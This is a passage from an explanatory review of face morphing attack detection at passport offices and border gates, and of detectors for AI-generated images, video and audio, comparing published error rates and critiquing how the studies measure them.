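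The 1.1% figure is from *XSA-MAD* (Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts CLIP more elaborately. The researchers had ChatGPT write 40 descriptions of a genuine face and 40 of a morph, each covering identity, facial geometry, texture and consistency. They first adapt CLIP's text side until the two groups of descriptions are far apart, then adapt the image side so that each SMDD training image lands near the descriptions of its own class. They reason that a concept such as "a blend of two identities" should apply to morphs from any generator, while seams and smoothing depend on the tool.

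The table compares XSA-MAD with a version that skips the text stage and with Inception-MAD, an older detector without a language component. All three were trained on SMDD.

| Test morphs | Inception-MAD, EER | Image stage only, EER | XSA-MAD, EER | XSA-MAD, misses at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceMorpher (landmarks) | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 15.7% |
| OpenCV (landmarks, training tool) | 7.5% | 5.3% | 10.8% | 27.5% |
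| WebMorph (landmarks) | 18.0% | 11.8% | 13.3% | 61.0% |
| MIPGAN-I (GAN) | 10.9% | 11.3% | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| MIPGAN-II (GAN) | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| MorDIFF (diffusion) | 5.3% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Mean of the six sets | 9.7% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 21.1% |

XSA-MAD detects GAN and diffusion morphs well, as intended. Its EER is 2.9% on MIPGAN-II, where Xception was close to guessing in 2022. But it does worse than Inception-MAD on FaceMorpher and on morphs from the same script that made its training morphs. The text stage lowered the error on all three generated sets but raised it on all three landmark sets, for a net improvement of only 0.7 percentage points.

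Jin and colleagues call this a trade-off, because the method prioritizes contradictions in identity over blended pixels. The wording of the morph descriptions may also contribute. Each begins "A generative morph spoof", which fits an image from a GAN or diffusion model better than two real photos averaged by a website. XSA-MAD may partly be detecting that a neural network generated the image, which would not help against WebMorph.

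At a 1% false alarm rate, XSA-MAD misses 21% of morphs on average and 61% of those made with WebMorph. The average weights the six sets of morphs equally, but a criminal could choose to use WebMorph.

### What 204 genuine photos can measure

The test set has 204 genuine photos, so a 1% false alarm rate means about two wrongly flagged photos, and the two or three oddest genuine photos determine the threshold. If a detector flags two of the 204, its actual false alarm rate on similar photos could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.5%. Across a million applications, that is roughly 1,000 to 35,000 wrongly flagged people. Even this range is too narrow, because the 204 photos show only 102 people under the same lighting.

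The differences between morphing tools are more reliable than the miss rates themselves. The same 204 photos set the threshold for all six sets, and the gap between XSA-MAD's miss rates of 61% on WebMorph and 3% on MorDIFF is far too large to be chance. But the WebMorph rate falls to 26% at a 10% false alarm rate and to 5% at 20%, so even a small shift in the threshold could change the 61% considerably.

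Some published numbers in this literature can't be right. Con-Text Net A is listed with an equal error rate (EER) of zero on FaceMorpher, which means that some threshold separates every morph from every genuine photo, but its listed miss rate on the same morphs at a 1% false alarm rate is 99.9%. Jin and colleagues include the 99.9% figure in their comparison, which raises Con-Text Net A's average miss rate from about 49% to 69%.

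### Statistics of fine detail

*R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) also adapts CLIP, but guides it with measurements of the photo's edges and fine texture. A Laplacian filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, maps these features, and R-FLoRA computes the mean, variance and energy of the map in each small patch. It uses these statistics to set how strongly the added weights alter CLIP's processing of each photo, and to adjust CLIP's representation of each patch. When Ramachandra removed the statistics, the EER on his development set rose from 4.9% to 15.8%.

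He trained the detector on one of two photo collections, tuned it on the other, and tested it on two more. The EER was between 4% and 7% on morphs made from FRLL photos, and between 15% and 20% on those from MS40, another studio collection. Nine competing methods did worse in every comparison. MADation had an EER of 28% to 50%, and a self-supervised detector, of the same family as SelfMAD, had one of 28% to 38%.

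Ramachandra used the same seven morphing methods to make the morphs in all four collections, so the test included new photos but no new morphing methods. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether R-FLoRA copes with unseen morphing techniques, although he presents the results as evidence that it does. An EER of 15% to 20% on familiar methods suggests that the photos matter a lot.

Removing fine detail from an image also weakens detectors that depend on it. R-FLoRA's EER on FRLL rose from 4.0% to 8.7% with light blurring of the test images, to 22.7% with stronger blurring, and to 12.8% with heavy JPEG compression. Ramachandra used only digital images and says print-and-scan photos would need additional calibration. He also leaves open how the detector would respond to morphs designed to suppress the traces it uses.

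### Asking a general model

Ivanovska and Štruc (2026), in *Emergent Morphing Attack Detection in Open Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested 19 openly available models that accept both images and text, none of which had any special training on morphs. They showed each photo to every model and asked whether it was a morphing attack, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The probability that a model assigned to "yes" was its score.

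The best of the 19 models, LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B, had an average EER of 2.75% across nine sets, ahead of SelfMAD at 3.58% and MADation at 19.37%. This is impressive for a general model, but it is a weaker guide to performance on the next generator, because the researchers picked the best model using the same test sets that supply its score, which favours a lucky model. Its lead over SelfMAD is 0.8 percentage points, or fewer than two photos on a set with 204 genuine ones. The average model had an EER of 19.5%. A LLaVA model of the same size built on a different language model had 11.4%, and a much larger LLaVA had 14.1%. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, was almost perfect on MorDIFF, at 0.5%, but far worse than guessing on a different set of diffusion morphs, at 74.5%.

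Detailed instructions didn't reliably help either. When Ivanovska and Štruc told the models to look for ghosting and blended edges, or to focus on the eyes and mouth, most small and medium-sized models did worse, while the larger ones tended to improve.

### Are diffusion morphs the hardest to detect?

XSA-MAD's lowest error is on MorDIFF, and SRL-MAD had an EER of zero on it. But Kiran Raja told the May 2026 workshop that diffusion morphs are the hardest to detect. Biometric Update reports that they reached "up to 99.8 percent" in his tests but doesn't explain what the percentage measures. It could be a miss rate at some threshold or the share of morphs that fooled a face recognition system, so it shouldn't be compared with an EER until that is known.

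Claims that new diffusion morphs are harder to detect often rest on measurements of something other than detection. *StableMorph* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) adapts Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to one photo of each of two people. It then averages the two adaptations, blends the two people's face recognition embeddings and generates a new portrait from the result. The adaptation takes about 33 minutes per person, and each morph takes about a minute. The portraits include hair, shoulders and clothes, and lack the usual ghost outlines. In one comparison they scored 96.5 for sharpness, against 95.7 for the genuine photos and 75.3 for MorDIFF. Some have obvious defects, such as a hand in front of the face, but an attacker can generate several and keep the best.

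Kabbani and colleagues conclude that such images are harder for people and software to detect. But they tested only image quality and the ability to fool face recognition, and ran no morph detector. A sharp image without ghost outlines is probably harder for a passport officer to spot, but software may use other clues. StableMorph's images scored far above the genuine photos on an overall measure of face quality, 85 against 57, and a detector could learn to treat such high scores as suspicious. Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Arc2Morph*, likewise compare their new generator with older ones by how well they fool face recognition. This matters at the border gate, but it doesn't show how well a detector would do.

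Much of the conflict disappears when different kinds of diffusion morph are considered separately. Ivanovska and Štruc tested the same detectors on three diffusion sets. MorDIFF (2023) is the simplest. Morph-PIPE adds a step that pushes the generated face towards both identities. Zander Blasingame and Chen Liu's *Greedy-DiM* (2024) searches for the best match to both people while it generates the image. The table gives EERs for two detectors trained on SMDD (MixFaceNet and PW-MAD), one trained on a wide variety of morphs (UBO-R3), another supervised detector (AAW-MAD), SelfMAD, and the best general model.

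| Detector | MorDIFF | Morph-PIPE | Greedy-DiM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFaceNet | 5.9% | 33.7% | 39.7% |
| PW-MAD | 11.3% | 20.4% | 42.2% |
| UBO-R3 | 3.4% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| AAW-MAD | 13.2% | 29.9% | 1.5% |
| SelfMAD | 1.0% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 8.3% | 0.5% | 7.4% |

MixFaceNet looks like a decent detector of diffusion morphs on MorDIFF but is close to guessing on Greedy-DiM. XSA-MAD's 1.9% and SRL-MAD's zero come from the plainest of the three sets, so they are weak evidence about performance on the other two or on StableMorph. Yet Greedy-DiM was by far the easiest for AAW-MAD, so how hard a generator's morphs are to detect depends on whether they contain traces that the particular detector uses.

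Raja advised including diffusion morphs in training data. UBO-R3's results suggest that varied training data helps, since its error stayed below 11% on all three sets. But this requires developers to have examples of a generator's output before criminals use it.

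## Comparing a passport photo with a live one

A border gate takes a picture of the traveller, evidence that single-image detectors lack. This picture can serve as the reference because the traveller can't replace it.

Face recognition already compares the live photo with the passport photo, but a match only requires a similarity above a fairly low threshold. *SFDemorpher* (Ismayilov and Spreeuwers, 2026) tested a recognition model called AdaFace on FEI Morph V2, a set of morphs of 200 people, with a threshold of 0.331, at which about one pair of strangers in 10,000 matches. A genuine passport-style photo scored 0.88 on average against another photo of the same person, while a morph scored 0.40 against the criminal. A score of 0.40 would open the gate, but it is very low for an honest traveller, and a morph detector can use that difference.

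### Why no morph can closely match both people

An embedding works like an arrow of fixed length. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the accomplice and the criminal have a similarity of 0.2, their arrows are about 78 degrees apart. An ideal morph lies midway, about 39 degrees from each, so its similarity to either is 0.775. In general, if two people have a similarity of r, the midway morph has a similarity of √((1 + r)/2) to each. For look-alikes with a similarity of 0.6, that gives 0.894.

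No image can do better for both people at once. The angle from the accomplice to the morph and the angle from the morph to the criminal must add up to at least the angle between the two people, so a morph less than 39 degrees from one of them is more than 39 degrees from the other. This is true whether the image comes from a landmark script, a GAN or a diffusion model. A better tool can remove seams and ghost outlines, but the morph must still resemble both people to be useful. This is the main reason to expect differential detectors to work better than single-image detectors on unseen generators.

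The conflict helps a detector only if genuine pairs score higher than morphs can. A genuine pair scoring 0.9 would be well above the first morph's 0.775 but barely above the look-alikes' 0.894.

### Subtracting embeddings and subtracting faces

In *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020) subtract one photo's embedding from the other's and train a classifier on the differences. The classifier is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, here genuine pairs and pairs containing a morph. The differences hold more information than a single similarity score because two equally similar pairs can differ in different ways. The classifier may learn that a new expression changes some of the numbers and a second identity changes others.

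The face recognition network gets no training on morphs, so it can't learn the quirks of a few morphing tools. Scherhag and colleagues made morphs with four tools and reported an EER below 3%. Chaudhary, Aghdaie and colleagues (2021) note in *Differential Morph Face Detection using Discriminative Wavelet Sub-bands* that the method outperformed the others in NIST's test, though none of the early entries was accurate enough for practical use.

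Demorphing tries to undo the blend. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2018), in *Face Demorphing*, use the live photo from the gate to recover the face of the passport's legitimate owner, the accomplice. In its simplest form, the method treats the passport photo as a weighted average of two aligned faces:

passport photo = (1 − w) × accomplice + w × criminal

If the traveller is the criminal, subtracting w times the live photo from the passport photo and dividing by (1 − w) leaves the accomplice's face. If the passport is genuine, the same calculation leaves the honest traveller's own face. Face recognition software then compares the result with the live photo, and a low similarity suggests a morph.

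The true w is unknown at the gate, so it has to be estimated. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers used the recommended value of 0.3 when they tested this method. With that value, if the real blend was half and half, the result would still be about 29% criminal, down from 50% in the passport photo. Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues (2024) object in *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* that real morphs are rarely simple weighted averages, and that small errors in locating the landmarks can spoil the result.

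SFDemorpher replaces this arithmetic with a neural network built around StyleGAN. It takes both photos and generates the face that should remain. Some earlier networks trained only on morphs, so they also altered genuine faces, which causes false alarms. On FEI Morph V2, the output of two such networks had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.68 to the genuine passport photo, compared with 0.89 for SFDemorpher. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers avoided most of this damage by alternating between morphs and genuine pairs during training. About 80% of the training data came from synthetic people, which partly solved the shortage of real passport photos paired with live ones.

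The generated face is also useful as evidence. If it shows a stranger, an officer has something to investigate, whereas a score alone gives no explanation. NIST has added a demorphing track to its morph test.

### Adding traces in the image

A detector that only compares identities can miss obvious defects. Di Domenico and colleagues show morphs with visible artefacts that the embedding-difference method passed as genuine. They attribute these errors to the robustness of face recognition networks, which makes the networks insensitive to such flaws.

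Their own detector, ACIdA, combines identity with image traces. One module classifies the difference between two embeddings. Another adds the output of a network trained to find morphing traces in the passport photo. A third module estimates the probability that the live person is the genuine holder, the accomplice or the criminal. ACIdA uses these probabilities to weight the other two scores:

final score = P(accomplice) × trace-and-identity score + P(genuine or criminal) × identity score

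The system is meant to rely on traces when the faces are too similar for comparing identities to show whether the passport photo is a morph. But the third module put only about two-thirds of pairs in the right category. Di Domenico and colleagues also tried an "oracle" that always used the right category. It cut the EER for accomplices from 10.2% to 0.6%, which they took as a sign that better sorting could greatly improve detection. But telling the system whether a pair is genuine also tells it whether the passport photo is a morph, so 0.6% isn't a realistic target.

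### Morphing the passport photo again

*Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) describes a method that blends the passport photo with the live photo and measures how much this increases its similarity to the live face. If the passport photo is genuine, blending two photos of one person should change little. If it is a morph, the blend contains more of the live person than the passport photo did, so the similarity should rise. The method needs no training on morphs.

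Let s be the similarity between the passport photo and the live photo. In the idealised geometry, the new blend lies midway between them, so its similarity to the live photo is √((1 + s)/2). The score is the increase in similarity, √((1 + s)/2) − s.

| Passport photo | s | Similarity after re-morphing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph of two people with a similarity of 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.167 |
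| Morph of look-alikes with a similarity of 0.6 | 0.894 | 0.973 | 0.079 |
| Genuine | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.075 |

The first morph stands out, but the look-alikes' morph is almost indistinguishable from the genuine photo. The re-morphing score depends only on s and falls steadily as s rises, so in this geometry a threshold on it catches exactly the same morphs as a threshold on plain similarity. Any extra information must come from how real re-morphs differ from the midpoint.

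Whether blending the passport photo with the live one (re-morphing) improves detection depends on the blending tool. Jin and colleagues compared plain similarity scores with re-morphing scores on the same pairs, averaging over four face recognition networks. On FEI Morph V2, with accomplices and criminals counted together, plain similarity had an equal error rate of 11%. Re-morphing lowered this to 7.2% with the diffusion tool MorDIFF and to 8.6% with the OpenCV landmark script, but raised it to 17% with StyleGAN2. Jin and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 changes the person's identity while rebuilding the photos, so the blend may not move towards the live face.

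On morphs made from FRLL photos, plain similarity already had an EER of 0.43%. OpenCV re-morphing reduced it to 0.10%, and MorDIFF raised it to 0.70%. These differences are meaningless because the set has only 102 genuine pairs, so each pair counts for almost a full percentage point.

### How well the comparison copes with new tools

The best evidence for the identity argument comes from the results Di Domenico and colleagues report for a hidden benchmark on the Bologna platform. The embedding-difference method had an EER of 4.5%, ACIdA 7.8% and the original demorphing method 14.2%. Five older methods, including detectors of texture patterns, had EERs from 33% to 55%.

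A 2021 detector that combined identity with traces had an EER of 23.4% on this benchmark. On AMSL, a public set of morphs, its EER was 0.1%, the same as that of the embedding-difference method. The public results therefore gave no indication that its error rate on hidden data would be five times as high as the other method's.

Chaudhary and colleagues found a reason why traces carry over badly from one morphing technique to another. They split photos into 48 bands of fine detail and measured how well each band separated morphs from genuine photos. The most useful bands varied with the technique, so they averaged the results over three techniques and kept the best 22. Other bands could be more useful for a fourth technique.

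Ismayilov and Spreeuwers tested SFDemorpher on 13 morphing tools, 12 of them absent from its training data. When the live person was the criminal, its equal error rate (EER) was below 0.3% on all three test sets. But AdaFace's plain similarity score, which involves no morph training, had EERs between 0.08% and 0.74% on the same sets. In this condition, therefore, most of SFDemorpher's success with unfamiliar tools came from good face recognition rather than demorphing.

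The 13 tools are a weaker test of how well SFDemorpher handles the newest morphs. Only one is clearly GAN-based, and SFDemorpher had trained on it. The list names no diffusion tool. NIST's test includes both GAN and diffusion morphs, and the best differential detectors in it did about as well on secret morphing software as on public software.

### The accomplice is harder to catch than the criminal

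A trusted camera may photograph either contributor to a morph, the criminal at the border or the accomplice when applying in person or travelling on the passport. A morph detector can therefore do well when the live photo shows one of them and badly when it shows the other.

Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues explain why the two cases differ in *Improving Accomplice Detection in the Morphing Attack*. An even blend has the best chance of matching both people in software, but a realistic morph looks more like the accomplice so that it gets past the official at the counter. The criminal's contribution is typically 30%. Some tools also paste the blended eyes, nose and mouth onto the accomplice's head, so the hair, ears and outline are entirely the accomplice's.

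In the idealised geometry, if two people's embeddings have a similarity of 0.2, a blend of 70% accomplice and 30% criminal has a similarity of 0.933 to the accomplice and 0.540 to the criminal. The accomplice would score higher against this morph than a genuine pair at 0.9, so any similarity threshold that caught the morph would also flag the genuine pair. Real morphs in FEI Morph V2 scored lower on average, at about 0.70 against the live accomplice and 0.40 against the live criminal, compared with 0.88 for genuine pairs.

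The table gives results on the earlier version of that set, FEI Morph V1, where 30% or 50% of each morph comes from the criminal. The first five rows come from Di Domenico and colleagues and the last two from Jin and colleagues, who warn that the test protocols may differ slightly. ArcFace and MagFace are face recognition models.

| Detector | EER, accomplice live | EER, criminal live | False alarms at 1% misses, accomplice live | False alarms at 1% misses, criminal live |
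|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture difference | 20.0% | 18.5% | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| Original demorphing | 16.0% | 2.7% | 61.8% | 5.0% |
| Embedding difference (ArcFace) | 17.8% | 6.8% | 77.0% | 29.5% |
| Embedding difference (MagFace) | 11.2% | 2.8% | 46.5% | 5.2% |
| ACIdA | 10.2% | 2.3% | 33.3% | 2.7% |
| Re-morphing with MorDIFF | 9.9% | 1.0% | 72.4% | 1.5% |
| Re-morphing with OpenCV | 10.5% | 1.0% | 46.5% | 3.4% |

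Every detector that uses identity did much worse with the accomplice. The texture detector did about equally badly in both conditions. ACIdA's trace network, tested alone, had an EER of 12.5% in both because it never uses the live photo. Adding traces to identity lowered the false alarm rate for accomplices from 46.5% to 33.3%, but that still means flagging a third of honest applicants.

SFDemorpher's results, like the others, show that a morph is easier to detect when the criminal is in front of the camera than when the accomplice is. The test names can suggest the opposite, because Ismayilov and Spreeuwers name each test after the person whose face they reconstruct. Their difficult "criminal restoration" test has the accomplice in front of the camera. On FEI Morph V2, SFDemorpher had an EER of 5.33% with the accomplice live and 0.25% with the criminal live. AdaFace's plain similarity had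 11.88% and 0.20%, and ACIdA had 10.50% and 2.25%.

Demorphing therefore matters most when the accomplice is the person being checked. There it more than halved the error of plain face recognition, although Ismayilov and Spreeuwers hadn't trained the network on that condition because the missing outer part of the criminal's face made training unstable. But to catch 99% of these morphs, SFDemorpher would flag 21% of genuine pairs, or 210,000 in every million genuine applications. To catch 90%, it would flag 2.25%, or 22,500.

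Checks at the passport office and the border gate can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Making a morph look more like the accomplice makes it less likely to be caught at the office, but also makes the criminal less likely to match it at the gate. The FEI morphs already had an average similarity of only 0.40 to the criminal, not far above AdaFace's match threshold of 0.331, so many of them could not look much more like the accomplice without failing to match the criminal. This only helps if the gate runs a morph detector as well as ordinary face recognition.

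### Look-alikes, old photos and weak recognisers

Look-alikes reduce the identity conflict that differential detectors measure. Di Domenico and colleagues tested four detectors, and all of them made more errors as the passport photo and the live face became more similar. If identical twins, the extreme case, had a similarity of 0.8, their midway morph would score 0.949 against each twin, above the genuine pair at 0.9.

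But twins hardly need a morph, because one can try to travel on the other's genuine passport. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of look-alikes with a similarity of 0.6, who would already match each other at AdaFace's threshold of 0.331, though a morph might still help them get past a human officer. Such pairs are rare among strangers, but a broker with many accomplices could search for them. If one in 10,000 random pairs matches, a broker with 1,000 accomplices would have about a 10% chance of finding one who matches a given criminal without morphing.

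If ageing lowers the similarity of an honest traveller's genuine pair from 0.9 to 0.75, the pair's re-morphing score rises from 0.075 to 0.185. The traveller then looks more suspicious than the morph of two dissimilar people did when its photo was new, with a score of 0.167. The criminal has aged too, so the morph's similarity would also fall, but a threshold that suits new passports would flag many people with old ones. A gate could adjust the threshold using the passport's expiry date, but it would then miss more morphs in older passports.

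The low error rates in the laboratory may be largely due to the use of recent photos. SFDemorpher's three test sets vary in expression, lighting or objects covering the face, but none deliberately pairs photos taken years apart. In *Face demorphing in the presence of facial appearance variations*, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2018) examined whether changes in the live face make their original method raise too many false alarms. They found little harm except in extreme conditions that are unlikely at a gate.

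Ismayilov and Spreeuwers also simulated poor images, using the accomplice condition. They changed the brightness, added noise, compressed the photos, reduced their resolution and imitated printing and scanning. Printing and scanning did the most harm, raising the EER from 5.33% to 6.73%. Similar processing harmed single-image detectors much more, which suggests that identity survives better than fine texture. But real gate photos are usually messier than simulated ones, because the traveller may be moving, in shadow or facing away from the camera.

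The choice of face recognition model made a bigger difference. SFDemorpher's EER in the accomplice condition was 5.33% with AdaFace, 6.3% with CurricularFace and 12.3% with ArcFace. ACIdA had a similar spread, from 10.2% with MagFace to 21.3% with the weakest of five models. An agency can therefore improve a detector by upgrading its recognition model, but the detector also inherits that model's weaknesses, including any tendency to confuse faces from some groups of people more often than others.

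When someone first applies by post or online, the passport office has no trusted photo to compare with the submitted one. If the applicant comes in, the office can take a photo, but then it could put that photo in the passport and wouldn't need a detector. At renewal, the office can compare the new photo with the earlier passport photo, though that could itself be a morph.

In *diffDeMorph*, Shukla and Ross (2025) try to recover both faces from the morph alone. They trained a diffusion model on synthetic faces blended with one landmark script and tested it on six kinds of morph, including GAN and diffusion morphs. By their measure, the recovered faces matched the originals in more than 99% of cases, at a setting where 10% of comparisons with the wrong person also matched. With a fixed threshold, the result depended on the recognition model. For WebMorph images, 99.8% of recoveries succeeded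 when measured with ArcFace, but only 40.3% when measured with AdaFace.

This could help investigators who already suspect a photo, since they could search a database for the second face. It is less useful for screening passport applications. Shukla and Ross measured how well the model separates known morphs, and a model trained to produce two faces may also produce two from an honest applicant's photo.

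### What video adds

Many gates record a short video as the traveller approaches. A detector can compare the passport photo with every frame and give less weight to blurred or badly lit ones, so one bad frame matters less. *Every Frame You Take* (Di Domenico, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition for such detectors. The organisers ranked entries on two datasets, using the EER and the false alarm rates at several fixed miss rates. Biometric Update reports that the competition drew 24 valid submissions with promising results.

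Most of the benefit to expect from using several video frames comes from averaging their similarity scores. If the scores had independent random errors, averaging nine of them would cut the error to a third. The real gain is smaller because frames taken seconds apart share the same camera, lighting and often the same pose, so their errors are not independent. Video also doesn't help with ageing or look-alikes, because every frame shows the traveller at today's age and a look-alike resembles the morph in every frame.

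### Asking a general model to compare the photos

Ramachandra and Li (2026), in *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, gave the passport photo and the live one to GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, and asked whether the passport photo was a morph. Without training the model, they had it write 50 instructions, tried each on photos of ten people and kept the one with the best results, counting missed morphs most heavily. They then tested that instruction on 40 other people, using 40 genuine pairs and 120 morph pairs, with 40 morph pairs each from a landmark tool, a GAN and a diffusion tool. The model judged every pair three times, and a single "morph" verdict was enough to flag the pair.

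The chosen instruction missed 23 of the 120 morphs, or 19.2%, while a hand-written one missed 70%. Neither flagged any of the 40 genuine pairs, but with so few pairs, the real false alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. In a separate experiment, further rounds of automatic rewriting didn't improve the instructions.

GPT-4o missed 23 of the 40 landmark morphs in the test but caught every GAN and diffusion morph. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that detectors will miss the output of new generators. The winning instruction may explain the result, because it was to look for "unnatural transitions, blending artefacts, and texture inconsistencies", which are traces in the image. GPT-4o may have been recognising generated pictures, much as XSA-MAD did better on GAN and diffusion morphs than on landmark ones.

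Ramachandra and Li didn't test the model without the live photo, so their experiment can't show how much the model used the identity conflict. They suggest that landmark morphs may need stronger use of identity evidence. They accessed GPT-4o through a model name that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version at any time. Changing only the instruction's wording moved the miss rate from 70% to 19%, so an agency would have to test its exact instruction again after every update.

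## Detectors of AI-generated media outside the laboratory

A border gate can photograph the traveller, but a journalist who receives a suspicious video rarely has a trusted recording to compare it with. Most detectors of AI-generated media therefore judge an item alone, as single-image morph detectors do. Researchers usually score them by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

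### Fakes that people sent in

A deepfake is a picture, video or audio recording, usually of a person, made or altered with AI. Most older test sets contain deepfakes that researchers made with a few known tools. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead collects media that was already circulating. Its main source was TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site that checked suspicious media for journalists and fact-checkers from April 2024 and for the public from September. Users uploaded files, sent links or tagged a bot on X. The collection also includes X posts that Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated. It has 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

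Seven people labelled the data. They searched for the original of each item, consulted fact-checking organisations and looked for signs such as merged fingers or badly synchronised lips. They left out items they couldn't decide on. When the team lead rechecked a tenth of the data, the labels differed for 6.6% to 9% of items, depending on the medium. Chandra and colleagues infer that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy. But two labellers can agree and both be wrong, and the items they left out were probably the hardest to label.

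People mostly send in media that they can't judge themselves, so this test is harder than a random sample of online content would be. The audio part is easier than it looks, though, because it over-represents fakes that detectors already catch. When the team couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

Chandra and colleagues ran three public detectors for each medium, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

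| Detector | Medium | AUC on older test sets | AUC on the 2024 collection | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
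| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 or 0.73 |

They put the average fall at 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their own video figures give about 41%. Since guessing scores 0.5, even the smallest of these falls removes most of a detector's ability to tell real media from fake.

The image detector UFD flagged 99.9% of the fakes and 99% of the genuine images, yet it had the highest F1 score of the three image detectors, at 0.77. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right. Because 61% of the images are fake, a detector that flags everything scores well on this measure.

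### What retraining and commercial tools recovered

Retraining helped the audio detectors most. GenConViT also improved a lot, but it still missed 35% of fake videos and flagged 17% of genuine ones. The image detectors gained only 4.5% on average, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to too few training images. They give two figures for the retrained NPR, and the lower one fits that average. The training and test fakes came from the same year and the same sources, so these results show that training on recent examples helps, but not how long the benefit lasts.

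The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop. None of the models had seen the data, and contracts prevented the team from naming the best ones. The best image model caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake, which implies that it flagged about 1% of genuine images. A different table lists a more accurate model that caught 79% of the fakes but, by the same calculation, flagged about 4% of genuine images. The best audio model missed 16% of fakes and flagged about 7% of genuine recordings. The best video model missed 23% of fakes and flagged about 21% of genuine videos, which is far too many false alarms for routine screening.

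Without a reference photo, the image detector caught 71% of fakes at a 1% false alarm rate, which is about as good as the leading differential morph detector that Mei Ngan of NIST described in 2026. The image detector's flags were nearly always right, partly because most of the images were fake. If only one in 1,000 images on a platform were fake, about 6% of its flags would be right.

The best retrained public detectors came within three percentage points of the commercial ones' accuracy on video and audio. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their training data.

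Some fakes were still hard to detect even after retraining. Accuracy was 17% lower on videos that mixed real and altered faces, and 35% lower on videos altered outside the face, such as by changing an object or place. Background music lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18% and made them miss more fakes. This is a serious weakness because anyone can add music to a recording.

### Tests on the generators of 2025 and 2026

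Newer tests with newer tools show the same pattern. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 with as many real images of similar subjects. It tested 15 published detectors without retraining them, and most were about 50% accurate. One detector, AIDE, correctly classified 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the generated ones.

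After retraining on 5% of the collection, AIDE reached 87% accuracy. Ding and colleagues' own detector, MAFDNet, reached 88.5%, missing 12.7% of generated images and flagging 10.3% of real ones as generated. The training images came from all 26 generators, so the retrained detectors were tested only on generators they had already seen. Even so, three of them stayed below 60%. The team also resaved every image as a JPEG, so compression may explain part of the drop in accuracy before retraining.

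*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) provides a cleaner test of unseen generators, using 33 that were absent from the training data. A detector called B-Free was 98.9% accurate on an early version of Stable Diffusion and 72.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, but 92.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro. A generator's age therefore doesn't fully explain the detector's accuracy. Some new generators probably leave traces similar to those of older ones.

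For video, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, to make 2,420 clips of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best, GenD-PE, had an AUC of 0.70 and an EER of 36%. Another, PwTF-DVD, had an AUC of 0.93 on one generator but 0.27 on Veo 3.1, so it usually rated Veo's clips as more genuine than real footage.

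Shykula and colleagues also retrained GenD-PE on clips from a single new generator. Training on HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised its AUC on Veo 3.1 from 0.77 to 0.96 but left its AUC on Kling 3.0 at 0.70. Training on LTX 2.3 lowered its average AUC over all generators. A developer can't easily tell in advance which generator's clips will improve a detector.

Volunteers who watched muted five-second clips recognised 52.6% of the generated ones and 76% of the real ones. They called LTX clips that started from a real photo fake about as often as real videos (25% and 24%). Three of the detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same clips, so software can still use traces that people don't notice.

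### Results at low false alarm rates

AUC is a poor measure of how well a detector works when it must rarely flag genuine photos as fake. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest 2026 successor to Deepfake-Eval-2024 for images, reports both the share of fakes missed and the share of genuine photos flagged. It combines 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated, found through news stories, fact-checks and social posts, with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It tests ordinary visual detectors, multimodal models (which take both images and text) specialised in forensics, and general-purpose multimodal models. The table shows a selection.

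| Detector | Type | AI images caught | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | Visual | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| B-Free | Visual | 36.3% | 3.1% |
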